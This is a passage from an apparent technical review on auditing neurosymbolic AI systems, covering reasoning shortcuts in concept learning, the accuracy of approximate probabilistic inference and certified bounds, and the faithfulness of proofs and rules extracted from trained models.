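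Galván-López and colleagues compared this method with one of their own, Soft-PNet, which also uses prototypes but searches a stored list of symbol combinations that fit the answer. Both methods used one labelled image per concept and altered copies of it. A third method, soft grounding, searched combinations that fit the answer without any concept labels. The percentages are averages over ten runs.

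| Task | Method | Labelled images per concept | Answer accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, new pairs | Soft grounding | 0 | 5.1 | 27.3 |
| | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 1 | 73.8 | 85.4 |
| | Soft-PNet | 1 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Soft grounding | 0 | 75.8 | 31.8 |
| | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 1 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| | Soft-PNet | 1 | 89.8 | 98.6 |
| Patterns of shapes | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 1 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
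| | Soft-PNet | 1 | 81.6 | 90.3 |

In the Sudoku task, the system sees a completed board of handwritten digits and decides whether it is valid. Validity does not depend on which digit is which, so the system can match the four names to the four digits in any of 24 ways and still judge boards correctly. The 23 incorrect matchings are shortcuts. Soft grounding judged three quarters of the boards correctly while misreading two thirds of the digits. Adding four labelled images, one for each digit, raised concept accuracy to nearly 99%. Answer accuracy is lower because one misread digit among 16 can make a valid board look invalid.

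A model that has learned a shortcut can fail on unfamiliar data, as the sums show. Training used only pairs in which both digits were even or both were odd, and the test used mixed pairs. Soft grounding got only 5% of these sums right. The prototypes did not always prevent shortcuts either. Concept accuracy for Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that learned shortcuts.

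The Soft-PNet paper also calls the labelled examples the most important part of the method, but its Sudoku test does not clearly support this. Concept accuracy fell to 90% without the labelled examples to guide the search, but it fell further, to 73%, with the examples and only one stored candidate combination per board.

Takemura and Inoue try to prevent shortcuts without prototypes, by encoding the rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for one statement. An error in the rules can then be traced directly to the prediction that caused it. One of their tests is an rsbench task with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With digits from 0 to 4, three readings fit all four sums. A network can read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and Inoue report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. But under one of their rules, if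 the sum is 5, the images must show a 2 and a 3, in that order, and the other rules have the same form. This amounts to labelling every digit, because each sum then determines both digits, so the improvement may be due more to the rules than to the matrix.

### Reporting shortcuts instead

BEARS, a 2024 method by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, leaves the shortcuts in place but is designed to reveal them. It trains several networks on the same answers and rewards them for disagreeing about the symbols. In the driving task, one network might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Their averaged predictions are uncertain about both, but the networks agree on green lights because the answers determine what that symbol means. BEARS needs no concept labels, and 5 to 10 networks were enough in the experiments. It identified a model's unreliable symbols better than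 other ways of estimating uncertainty did. A later method by van Krieken and colleagues gets a similar effect from a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step so that they can depend on one another. It equalled or beat BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy with unfamiliar data.

Such a warning can save labelling effort, because people can label only the symbols for which the networks give different outputs. According to Marconato and colleagues, this works better than using a single network's uncertainty, since a single network tends to be confident even about symbols it has learned with the wrong meaning.

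The table compares the costs of the main remedies.

| Remedy | Concept labels needed | Other costs | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | Up to every combination | Annotators' time | Removes them if the labels cover enough |
| Prototypes | One or a few per concept | Concepts must form distinct clusters | Removes many |
| Extra rules | None | Expertise; impossible for some tasks | Removes some |
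| Extra tasks | None | Answers for every task | Removes some or all |
| Separate reading of objects | None | A way to find the objects | Removes some |
| Reconstruction | None | A second network | Removes mergers but not swaps |
| BEARS | None | Training 5 to 10 networks | Reports them |
| Diffusion model | None | More computation | Reports them |

Most of the successes come from handwritten digits and simple shapes. Researchers have tried four remedies on the driving pictures, including direct labelling and prototypes, but none prevented all the shortcuts, according to the summary by Marconato and colleagues.

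## What does approximate inference do to an audit?

The probability that a probabilistic logic hybrid outputs may differ from the one its rules imply, even if every symbol has its intended meaning. Except in small models, the exact calculation can take too long, so developers approximate it, and the output then depends on the approximation as well as the rules.

### Why exact answers are expensive

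The last step of inference in ProbLog and DeepProbLog is weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the assignments that make a formula true. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) gives the example "(a or b) and (not b or c)", where a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and their probabilities add up to 0.475.

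Each added statement doubles the number of truth assignments. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. As far as anyone knows, this is harder than deciding whether a solution exists, which is itself NP-hard. Even approximating the count with a guarantee is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the count is easy to compute for many formulas.

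Computing a probability can be hard even when the rules are trivial to apply. To find the probability that two handwritten numbers add up to 135, a system has to consider every pair with that sum. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) counts 64 such pairs of two-digit numbers. Each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by about ten, so for 15-digit numbers there are around 10^15.

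Compiling the rules into a circuit often avoids this enumeration. For example, a query with ten independent proofs, each resting on a single fact with probability 0.1, has 1,024 possible worlds. Adding the ten probabilities would double-count, as with burglaries and earthquakes, and give 1. A circuit avoids this by separating the case where the first fact is true from the case where it is false and the second is true, and so on. This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (…)), which takes ten steps and comes to 0.651. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the software can reuse it when the probabilities change.

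The problem is size. *DNF Sampling for ProbLog Inference* (Shterionov, Kimmig and colleagues, 2010) points out that the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Even after the software has found every proof, separating the overlapping ones can make the circuit explode in size. In *DPNL* (2026), Valentin, Genevès and colleagues asked ProbLog for the probability that a path connects two points in a random network. ProbLog finished with five points but ran out of time with seven, which have 49 possible links and therefore more than 500 trillion possible worlds. Marra and colleagues note that graphics processors can evaluate circuits faster but do not remove the underlying growth.

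If the circuit is small enough, an auditor gets the exact answer apart from rounding, but rounding can matter. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) reports that the standard number format on computers is prone to underflow and overflow in these calculations, and recommends formats with a wider range. For example, a product of 400 probabilities of 0.1 is 10^−400, which the standard format stores as zero.

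### Training with approximate slopes

Training a neural predicate also requires slopes, like the 0.4 for the first coin in DeepProbLog's coin game. That slope is the probability of winning if the coin lands heads (1) minus the probability of winning if it lands tails (0.6). Maene and colleagues prove that every slope is a difference of this kind between two weighted model counts. Exact slopes are therefore as hard to compute as exact probabilities, and approximating them with a guarantee is again NP-hard.

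Estimating gradients by sampling can become easier during training. When a network was learning to add four-digit numbers, the estimates were useless at first but became accurate after about 700 training steps, once the network was more confident about the digits. But in the worst case, the network has to get nearly all the symbols right before sampling works, and the fraction it can get wrong shrinks as the problem grows.

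Maene and colleagues compared approximate slopes with exact ones on 274 formulas from three model-counting competitions and 100 test cases based on rules for a driving data set. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if the approximate slopes point in the same direction as the exact ones and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Each range spans the averages for the three competitions.

| Method | Competition formulas | Driving rules |
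|---|---|---|
| Sampling only worlds that satisfy the formula | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Treating the parts of the formula as independent | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 100 proofs chosen to cover the most probability | some timed out | 0.69 |
| Single most probable world | some timed out | 0.61 |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 draws | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

Maene and colleagues developed the method in the first row, which requires solving NP-hard problems. They also used the fast approximations to optimise 33 easier formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, which exact solvers handle easily. None of the fast methods succeeded consistently, though Maene and colleagues caution that other tasks might give different results. An auditor should still find out how the developers trained a system, even if it now uses exact inference, because errors from an earlier approximation may have affected its weights.

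### Sampling

ProbLog can estimate a probability by simulation. It randomly sets each uncertain fact to true or false according to its probability, checks whether the query follows, and repeats this many times. The estimate P is the share of samples in which the query was true. Shterionov and colleagues use 2√(P(1 − P)/N) as the 95% margin of error for N samples. For the query with ten proofs, 10,000 samples give 0.651 to within about 0.01. An auditor can rerun the simulation and conclude that the exact answer is probably in that range.

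The formula is misleading for rare events. Suppose an accident has a probability of one in a million. With 10,000 draws, there is a 99% chance of seeing no accidents, in which case the estimate and the formula's margin of error are both 0. The auditor can conclude only that the probability is likely below about 3 in 10,000. The number of draws needed for a given relative error is inversely proportional to the probability, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% would take hundreds of millions of draws.

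Markov logic has no independent facts to draw, so its samplers move from one possible world to another and count how often the query is true. A simple sampler updates one statement at a time and can get stuck. Suppose the only rule says that Anna and Bob have the same smoking habits, and it has weight 10. By symmetry, Anna smokes with probability 0.5. But if the sampler starts in a world where both smoke, it can only reach the world where neither does by passing through one where just one of them smokes, and it takes that first step about once in 22,000 updates. Until then, its estimate of the probability that Anna smokes is 1.

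Poon and Domingos designed MC-SAT for rules like this. At each step, the algorithm takes the rules that the current world satisfies and keeps each one with probability 1 − e^−w, where w is the rule's weight. It then picks the next world at random from all those that satisfy the rules it kept. In the earlier example, Anna smokes and the smoking rule has weight 1.5, so the algorithm keeps the rule 78% of the time when the current world satisfies it. If Anna has cancer in the current world, she is healthy in the next one with probability 0.22 × 0.5, or 0.11. If she is healthy, she has cancer in the next one with probability 0.5. In the long run she has cancer in 82% of the worlds, which is the correct probability.

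Picking at random from all the worlds that satisfy a set of rules is hard, so in practice MC-SAT approximates that step as well. Maene and colleagues note that samplers of this general kind can need exponentially many steps on combinatorial problems before their samples represent the whole distribution. An auditor can start several runs from different worlds. If the runs disagree, at least one is unreliable, but even runs that agree may all have missed the same region.

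### Keeping the best proofs

*Scallop* (2023), a paper on a programming language of the same name, describes a method that keeps only the k most probable proofs of a query and lets the user choose k. For the query with ten proofs, k = 1 gives a probability of 0.1, k = 3 gives 0.271 and k = 9 gives 0.613. Only k = 10 gives the exact value, 0.651.

Valentin and colleagues point out that k sets how many proofs the system keeps, but the error depends on the probability of the proofs it discards. If one proof had probability 0.6 and the other nine had 0.01 each, the exact answer would be 0.635, and k = 1 would give 0.6. The same setting therefore produces an error of 0.035 on this query and 0.551 on the other, so an auditor who knows only k cannot tell how large the error is.

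The auditor can conclude that the exact probability is at least as high as the reported one, provided the proofs are valid and the software combines them correctly. The method overestimates the probability that the query is false, giving 0.729 instead of 0.349 at k = 3. It can also reverse a ranking. At k = 3, another query with a single proof of probability 0.3 would rank above the ten-proof query, although it is less than half as probable.

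Published tests mostly measure how often the final answer is right, which is a poor guide to errors in the probabilities. When Valentin and colleagues tested Scallop on identifying plants from their leaves, it was right 77% of the time whether it used only its best proofs or all of them. On sums of two-digit numbers, Scallop was right 83% of the time with its best proofs, compared with 91% for exact inference in the researchers' own system. On three-digit numbers, the figures were 75% and 87%. Scallop's results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 and 26 points.

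### Degrees of truth

PSL's optimisation is convex, so it does not have this kind of search error, and an auditor who solves the same problem again should get an equally good assignment of truth values. However, those values are not probabilities, and more computation would not turn them into probabilities.

The ten-proof query shows how far a PSL truth value can be from a probability. Suppose that ten PSL rules each state that the query is true if a certain fact is true, and every fact has truth value 0.1. A truth value of 0.1 for the query then satisfies all ten rules. If a weak extra rule favours low values, PSL returns 0.1, the same as with a single fact. A modeller can also write a PSL rule that adds up the support from the ten facts, and then the result is 1. Neither result approximates the query's probability, 0.651. An auditor can conclude from PSL's output how well an assignment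 satisfies the weighted rules. But the auditor should not compare a truth value with a limit on acceptable risk unless somebody has checked on real cases how often statements with that value turn out to be true.

Other relaxations are meant to compute probabilities. The product t-norm multiplies the probabilities of the parts of a formula as though they were independent. This is correct for the ten separate facts, where it gives 0.651. But in the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", both parts depend on b. The t-norm multiplies their probabilities, 0.55 and 0.925, to get 0.509, whereas the exact answer is 0.475. The method is fast and its output is repeatable, but running it for longer would not reduce the error.

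### Networks that imitate inference

A-NeSI replaces the calculation with a neural network that learns to predict its result. To create each training example, the program generates probabilities for the symbols, draws a value for each symbol from them, and applies the rules to get an answer. From many such examples, the network learns to predict the answer directly from the probabilities. It can then do this in a fraction of a second, however many possible worlds there are.

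van Krieken and colleagues tested the imitation by comparing it with a system that applies the addition rule to the most probable digits. On four-digit numbers the two were equally accurate, at about 92%. On 15-digit numbers the rule gave the right sum 76% to 77% of the time, while the network managed only 55% to 62%, depending on the version. In another task, the system had to find the cheapest path across a map from a computer game. It succeeded 95% of the time on maps of 12 by 12 squares and 17% of the time on maps of 30 by 30. van Krieken and colleagues suspect that on the larger maps the imitation was too inaccurate to give useful slopes for training.

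A-NeSI can also include a symbolic pruner, which blocks answers that the rules make impossible. An auditor can rely on that restriction if the pruner is correct, but the pruner does not make the probabilities of the remaining answers accurate. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a later thesis, notes that the method needs a suitable way to generate its training probabilities. Without one, accuracy on 15-digit sums fell to almost zero. The thesis adds that nobody had yet studied the method on more common weighted model counting problems.

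The imitation is another neural network that an auditor has to test. Good results on sampled cases support its use on similar cases. Developers can reduce this problem by using the imitation only in training. The finished system then applies the rules to the most probable symbols, as in the comparison above. An auditor can follow that calculation, although the most probable symbols do not always lead to the most probable answer.

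### Certified bounds

Some approximations return an interval that is certain to contain the exact answer. Renkens, Kimmig and colleagues (2014), in *Explanation-Based Approximate Weighted Model Counting for Probabilistic Logics*, search for proofs that a ProbLog query is true, which raise the lower bound, and for proofs that it is false, which reduce the upper bound. The ten-proof query is false only if all ten facts are false, which has probability 0.349. After finding three proofs that the query is true and the one proof that it is false, the method would report an interval from 0.271 to 0.651. Scallop would also give 0.271 with k = 3, but the interval shows the auditor how far the exact answer could be from that number.

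An interval also yields an estimate with a bounded error. Dubray, Schaus and Nijssen (2024), in *Anytime Weighted Model Counting with Approximation Guarantees for Probabilistic Inference*, multiply the two bounds and take the square root. In the example this gives 0.42, which is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.55 of the exact answer. Their program considers the most probable options first to narrow the interval quickly. It is an anytime method, meaning that a user can stop it at any point.

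ApproxDPNL, by Valentin and colleagues, extends such bounds to systems with neural predicates. It fixes the values of symbols one at a time and checks after each whether the answer is already settled. In a Sudoku, two 5s in the same row make the board invalid whatever the other cells contain, so the program can count all such boards as invalid without checking each one. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the cases it has not yet settled.

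*Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Renkens, Kimmig and De Raedt, 2015) also extended the 2014 method to larger programs by adding rules only when the search needs them. The table lists the sizes at which these methods have worked.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renkens and colleagues, 2014 | 62 queries about 150 web pages (5 minutes each); 500 about a gene network (10 minutes each) | Exact inference answered 15 and 258; bounds were close for most of the others |
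| Renkens and colleagues, 2015 | 500 queries about a biological network, 15 minutes each | Gap under 0.01 for 89 queries, from 0.01 to 0.25 for 272, and wider for 139 |
| Dubray and colleagues | 2,749 queries on Bayesian networks with up to tens of thousands of parameters; connections in power grids | On average, each bound had covered over 90% of the distance to the exact answer within 100 seconds |
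| Valentin and colleagues | Sums of two 8-digit numbers; 9 × 9 Sudokus of handwritten digits | Ran where exact inference timed out; answers were right 72% and 76% of the time |

These problems are far larger than the textbook examples, but the results have limits. The 2014 method answered none of the 500 queries in the 2015 test. For the power grids, Dubray and colleagues could measure convergence only where the exact answer was known, mostly on the easier queries. The Sudoku system started with a pretrained digit recogniser. The results for ApproxDPNL are accuracies and running times, so they do not show how narrow its intervals were on the largest problems.

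Accuracy is a poor substitute for that information. Valentin and colleagues varied how much error was allowed in ApproxDPNL's inference during training. Accuracy stayed close to that of exact inference up to an error setting of 0.4 on four-digit sums and 0.6 on two-digit sums. If the setting limits relative error, then at 0.4 the estimate for an exact probability of 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.7. A system can evidently learn to add with probabilities this rough, so an auditor cannot infer from correct sums that the probabilities are right.

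Certified bounds also take time to compute. On 8-digit sums, ApproxDPNL needed 1.9 seconds of reasoning per training example, more than 50 times as long as A-NeSI, for similar accuracy. The explanation-based method also suits Markov logic less well than ProbLog. In ProbLog a few facts can determine the answer to a query, whereas in Markov logic most formulas are soft and the truth of one statement typically depends on almost all the others. *Approximate Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (van Bremen and Kuželka, 2020) derives bounds that apply to Markov logic by exploiting the symmetry between interchangeable objects.

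### Is it enough that estimates converge?

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also depends on approximation. A system that learns its world model from data should ideally weight every candidate theory by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that calculating this exactly is typically intractable, and they suggest two substitutes. One is a neural network that learns to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability. They expect it to converge to the true posterior as it gets larger or trains for longer. The other is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps many candidate theories in parallel, reweights them as data arrive, and converges as the number of candidates grows.

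The definition of a guaranteed safe system in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows approximate inference. If no proof is available, it accepts an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, as long as the estimate converges with more computation.

Convergence is useful because more computation improves a sampler's estimate, whereas it will never correct the product t-norm's 0.509. But convergence guarantees accuracy only in the limit, and an auditor has to judge the number that the system reports today. Keeping the best k proofs also converges, and for the ten-proof query it gives the exact answer at k = 10. At k = 3, however, it reports 0.271, and an auditor who sees only that number cannot tell that it omits more than half of the true probability.

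Even the neural network's convergence is only expected, not guaranteed. A-NeSI likewise says that harder problems will probably need larger networks and longer training, but it gives no formula for how large or how long. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest estimating the network's error by sampling, which would reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose that theories with a total posterior probability of one in a thousand predict that an action will be catastrophic. A thousand independent samples from the true posterior would miss all of these theories 37% of the time, and a network that had wrongly learned to ignore them would never produce one.

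The definition also allows for proofs and firm bounds on the probability of harm, and these do answer the auditor's question, even if the bounds are far apart. If the acceptable risk is 0.001 and the certified upper bound is 0.0008, the auditor can approve the system without waiting for the estimate to converge. The auditor also knows not to approve it yet if the search has only lowered the upper bound to 0.3 so far.

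For strict limits, this takes a lot of searching. To certify that the probability of harm is below one in a million, a method like ApproxDPNL would have to show that cases with more than 99.9999% of the total probability are harmless. In the 2015 test on the biological network, only 89 of the 500 queries reached the narrowest category within 15 minutes. That category allowed a gap of up to 0.01, which is ten thousand times as wide as the one-in-a-million limit.

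## Are the explanations faithful to how the answer was computed?

Suppose DeepProbLog adds two handwritten digits and outputs "8" with probability 0.74, with the explanation that the first image shows a 3 and the second a 5. A faithful explanation reports what produced the answer, but people may mean any of three things by "faithful".

People who call an explanation faithful may mean that every step follows from the rules. The explanation in the earlier example is faithful in this sense, because 3 + 5 = 8. They may instead mean that it covers the calculation the software ran. The example does so almost completely, since the reading "3 and 5" contributed 0.72 to the probability and the omitted reading, "2 and 6", contributed the other 0.02. Or they may mean that it is faithful to the whole system, including the neural network. The example is not, because it leaves out why the network recognised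 a 3.

Marra and colleagues write that people can typically regard such models as interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A user can then trace which symbols led to a prediction, correct a wrong one, and perhaps retrain the model so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. They grant that these explanations are faithful only to the symbolic computation. They suggest studying how the network produced its symbols with methods used on any neural network, such as looking for the circuits inside it. Their argument is based on how the systems are built, and they report no measurements to support it.

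If the meaning a system has learned for a symbol differs from the intended one, a derivation can describe the computation correctly and still mislead. Marconato and colleagues point out that a car that has learned to report pedestrians as red lights would explain that it stopped for a red light when it had actually stopped for a pedestrian.

To be faithful to the inference, an explanation also requires that the software use the rules when it answers. Some developers use the rules only in training, to penalize outputs that break them. The finished network never applies those rules, so a derivation from them is a reconstruction. Marra and colleagues count this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit. The same problem arises if a network has learned to imitate inference, as in A-NeSI. The software could print a valid proof next to the probability, but it would not have computed the probability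 from that proof.

### Proofs and provenance in ProbLog

Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, define an explanation of a query as a minimal set of uncertain facts from which the query follows under the rules. In the burglar alarm program, "alarm" has two explanations: a burglary, with probability 0.1, and an earthquake, with probability 0.2. Software that reports only the best proof will name the earthquake, although once the alarm has rung, the probability of a burglary is 0.1 / 0.28 = 0.357. (For an earthquake it is 0.714. The two add up to more than 1 because both may have happened.)

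An auditor can check how much the best proof omits by comparing its probability with the query's. Kimmig and colleagues give the example of a network in which a direct link joins two points with probability 0.9 and a detour joins them with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two points are connected with probability 0.94, so the direct link accounts for nearly all of it. For the alarm, the best proof has probability 0.2, compared with 0.28 for the query.

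Provenance is a record of everything a result depends on. In ProbLog, it is a formula that joins all the proofs with "or". For the alarm, the formula is "burglary or earthquake". Exact inference computes the probability from this formula, so the formula is faithful to the inference as well as to the rules. But it can be too long to read. According to Kimmig and colleagues, a network with a few dozen links can easily have a million paths between two points. Their software handled tens of thousands of proofs for one query, far more than any auditor would read.

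Another candidate is the most probable world, also called the most probable explanation. In *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Vidal (2024) objects that a world may include choices irrelevant to the query and doesn't show the chain of inference. A bare set of facts has no irrelevant items but still doesn't show how the conclusion follows.

Vidal also notes that the most probable world may not contain the most probable proof. Suppose an alarm rings if its wiring is faulty (probability 0.4), or if a window is open and the wind is strong (0.6 each). The most probable proof is the faulty wiring, at 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the window and wind. But in the most probable world where the alarm rings, the window is open, the wind is strong and the wiring is fine. That world has probability 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216, while the most probable world with faulty wiring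 has probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. Two programs that both offer "the most probable explanation" could therefore give different causes without either being wrong.

Vidal proposes to show the proofs as trees, each with its probability, starting with the most probable. In the main example, a person has tested positive for covid and has been in contact with someone else who tested positive. The proof from the person's own test has probability 0.9. The proof from the contact has probability 0.147, because it also requires that the infection was passed on and that the person was unprotected. Together they give 0.915. "Unprotected" can be true in many ways, and for a query about two unprotected people, an older method would generate 144 nearly identical branches, which Vidal's notation merges into one.

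Vidal proves that the query is true in exactly those worlds that contain at least one of the listed explanations, so the complete list is faithful to the rules. The claim that the trees are easier to understand is based on a prototype.

The wording of such an explanation can still mislead. Vidal's software could translate the second proof into plain English as saying that the person has covid because of the contact, and was not protected because they wore no FFP2 mask and were not vaccinated. But nobody has observed whether the person wore a mask or was vaccinated, and the program gives a probability of 0.8 that they were vaccinated. The statements about the mask and the vaccination are conditions under which the proof would work, but a reader could easily take them for findings. A careful display would mark which statements are known and which are only assumed.

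Users can also shorten an explanation by choosing which predicates appear in it. *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022) represents each explanation as a small program and lets the user list the predicates that should be "visible". The shortened explanation still links the facts to the conclusion, but an auditor will not find a mistake in a predicate they have hidden.

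### Explaining a belief

A homeowner may instead ask why the system assigns a probability of 0.357 to a burglary. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013), Chajewska and Halpern distinguish explanations of observations from explanations of beliefs. A burglary would explain the observation that the alarm rang by being its cause. The belief that there may have been a burglary is explained by the evidence that the alarm rang.

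ProbLog's proofs run from causes to effects, so they suit the first kind of question better. The only proof of "burglary" is the program line that gives it a probability of 0.1. The probability rises to 0.357 because the ringing alarm rules out every world in which neither event occurred, and the proof doesn't include this step.

A faithful explanation of the belief would therefore need to include the proofs of the alarm and the proofs of the alarm together with a burglary, and show that the second total is divided by the first. It would also have to mention the earthquake, even though earthquakes play no part in burglaries. If earthquakes had probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the alarm would raise the probability of a burglary to 0.1 / 0.118, or about 0.85.

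### Why Markov logic has no single derivation

In Markov logic, even the alarm would have no proof of this kind. A statement's probability is a ratio of two sums over possible worlds, and every formula in the network affects the weight of every world. The formulas also have no direction. The rule that friends have similar smoking habits links Anna to Bob in the same way as Bob to Anna, so a derivation would have no natural starting point.

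In easy cases, an auditor can still divide an answer exactly among the rules. Suppose the friendship rule is the only rule and has weight 1.1, and Anna has two friends known to smoke. Each friendship adds 1.1 to the log odds that Anna smokes, for a total of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. The auditor can check this by addition. The shares are equal only in log odds, though. One smoking friend raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.75, and the other adds only 0.15.

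The division fails when an intermediate statement is unknown. Suppose Anna's only friend is Bob, nobody knows whether Bob smokes, and Bob's other friend, Dave, smokes. Anna then smokes with probability 0.625. Removing either the link between Anna and Bob or the link between Bob and Dave returns that probability to 0.5. Each link is responsible for the whole increase, so a list of contributions would add up to twice the effect.

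Software can score rules in this way, by removing each one and computing the answer again. The score correctly measures how the removal changes the model's answer, but it isn't a derivation, and it may change if the software removes rules in a different order or in groups. For MAP inference, the translation into possibilistic logic provides ordinary logical derivations, but these don't explain a probability such as 0.625.

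### Rules extracted from trained models

In the systems discussed so far, the rules existed before the answer did. Other systems first train a model made of numbers, then extract rules that are supposed to describe it. Many of them predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Anna is Bob's sister".

An influential example is Neural-LP, which *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced along with a technique for visualising the trained model as logical rules. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik observe that researchers often say without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and judge the rules by looking at them. They replace this with definitions that allow proof:

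- The rules are *sound* if, on any data, the model predicts every fact that the rules derive.
- The rules are *complete* if, on any data, the rules derive every fact that the model predicts.
- The rules are *faithful* if they are both sound and complete.

This standard is demanding because it covers all possible data. It is still weaker than requiring a report of what produced the answer, because two different sets of rules can derive the same facts.

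Neural-LP's rules can fail in both ways. Suppose a model has learned, with weight 0.5, the rule that company A depends on company C if A buys from some company B that buys from C. The model adds 0.5 for every such B and predicts a dependence if the total is above 0.75. With one such B, the total is 0.5 and the model doesn't predict a dependence. With two, the total is 1 and it does.

The extraction procedure lists every rule whose weight is above a threshold set by the user. At 0.4, it lists this rule, which derives a dependence from a single intermediary. The model doesn't make that prediction, so the list is unsound. At 0.75, the list is empty, and the model's prediction from two intermediaries has no explanation. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the rules are always sound if this threshold is at least as high as the one the model uses for its predictions. But they also prove that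 for some models no set of ordinary if-then rules is faithful. Such a rule can test whether an intermediary exists but not how many there are. If it applies to two intermediaries, it also applies when both are the same company.

On benchmarks built from the knowledge graphs Freebase and NELL, sound rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that Neural-LP predicted. On benchmarks built from WordNet, a database of English words, they typically derived 5% to 30%. An auditor who had only these rules would have no explanation for most of the predictions.

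Earlier evaluations could not have revealed this. *DRUM* (2019), which introduced a successor to Neural-LP, asked annotators to read down each system's list of rules and stop at the first that looked wrong. They got further down DRUM's lists. This test measures whether the rules are plausible, so a list could score perfectly and still have little to do with the model's predictions, while a rule that looks wrong may accurately describe a bad model.

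*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) shows that DRUM counts matches too, and that its extracted rules derived less than 7% of its predictions. It also proves that faithful extraction is possible with a richer rule language that can express counting. For example, one small model in the paper predicts that a patient has flu if they have been in contact with at least two people who have it. The extracted rule requires two contacts with flu and states that they must be different people. However, the general procedure takes exponential time, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

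One way round this is to explain only the predictions on one database, which took less than three minutes on each of their benchmarks. Another is to build the model so that faithful rules are easier to extract. The table lists model classes for which researchers have proved that faithful rules exist. The last two are graph neural networks, which pass numbers along the links of a graph. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

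| Model | What the model may not do | Form of the faithful rules |
|---|---|---|
| DRUM | No restriction | Rules that count matches; exponential time to extract |
| SMDRUM | Count matches | Rules that join several chains of facts; exponential time to extract |
| MMDRUM | Count matches or join several chains | Single chains of facts; quick to extract |
| Max-Neural-LP | Count matches | Single chains of facts |
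| Monotonic graph network, maximum only | Use negative weights or sums | Tree-shaped rules |
| Monotonic graph network, maximum or sum | Use negative weights | Tree-shaped rules that can require objects to be different |

A later paper, *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025), extends faithful extraction to monotonic graph networks that rank candidate facts with a separate scoring function.

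The drawbacks of these restrictions vary. Max-Neural-LP, which replaces the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, performed about as well as the original. MMDRUM matched DRUM on the Freebase benchmarks, but its F1 score was 62% against DRUM's 76% on one of the WordNet benchmarks, and 32% against 85% on the smallest NELL benchmark. MMDRUM can't express a rule as simple as "people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there", because the rule joins two facts about the same pair.

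Faithful rules can expose a model's mistakes. One of the top rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from an MMDRUM model of family relations is that x is y's sister if x is a daughter of z and z is y's mother. The rule doesn't require x and y to be different people, so it makes women their own sisters. Because the extraction is faithful, the model must make the same mistake. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists a rule from another trained model under which anyone who advises somebody is an assistant professor. The rule is wrong about real universities but sound for the model, so an auditor can predict that the model will mislabel full professors who advise students.

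Some models have no sound if-then rules to extract. Morris and colleagues trained R-GCN, a popular graph network that allows negative weights, on standard benchmarks. The models often reached high or nearly perfect accuracy, yet the researchers verified that no ordinary if-then rule was sound for any of them. With negative weights, a new fact can cancel a prediction, whereas an if-then rule without "not" still applies when facts are added. When the researchers set near-zero weights to zero during training, more sound rules appeared, but accuracy fell.

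Without a proof that the extracted rules match the model, researchers measure how often the two agree, and the result depends on what they compare. *LogicXGNN* (2025) found that earlier methods for graph networks measured agreement in an internal space of concepts that users never see. When it measured agreement on the explanations users receive, existing methods scored dramatically lower. Other methods extract rules using heuristics. *GLIDR* (2025) tried several on its own models and found that none worked best for every rule. One extracted rule for "niece" was a compromise between a rule about uncles and a rule about aunts.

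### "What if" explanations

People often want to learn from an explanation what would happen if something changed. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) examines when rules can answer such questions. In its example, smokers are more likely to carry matches. Finding matches in a coat (an observation) suggests that its owner smokes, but putting matches in the coat (an intervention) doesn't make the owner a smoker. A system that confuses observations with interventions will give bad advice.

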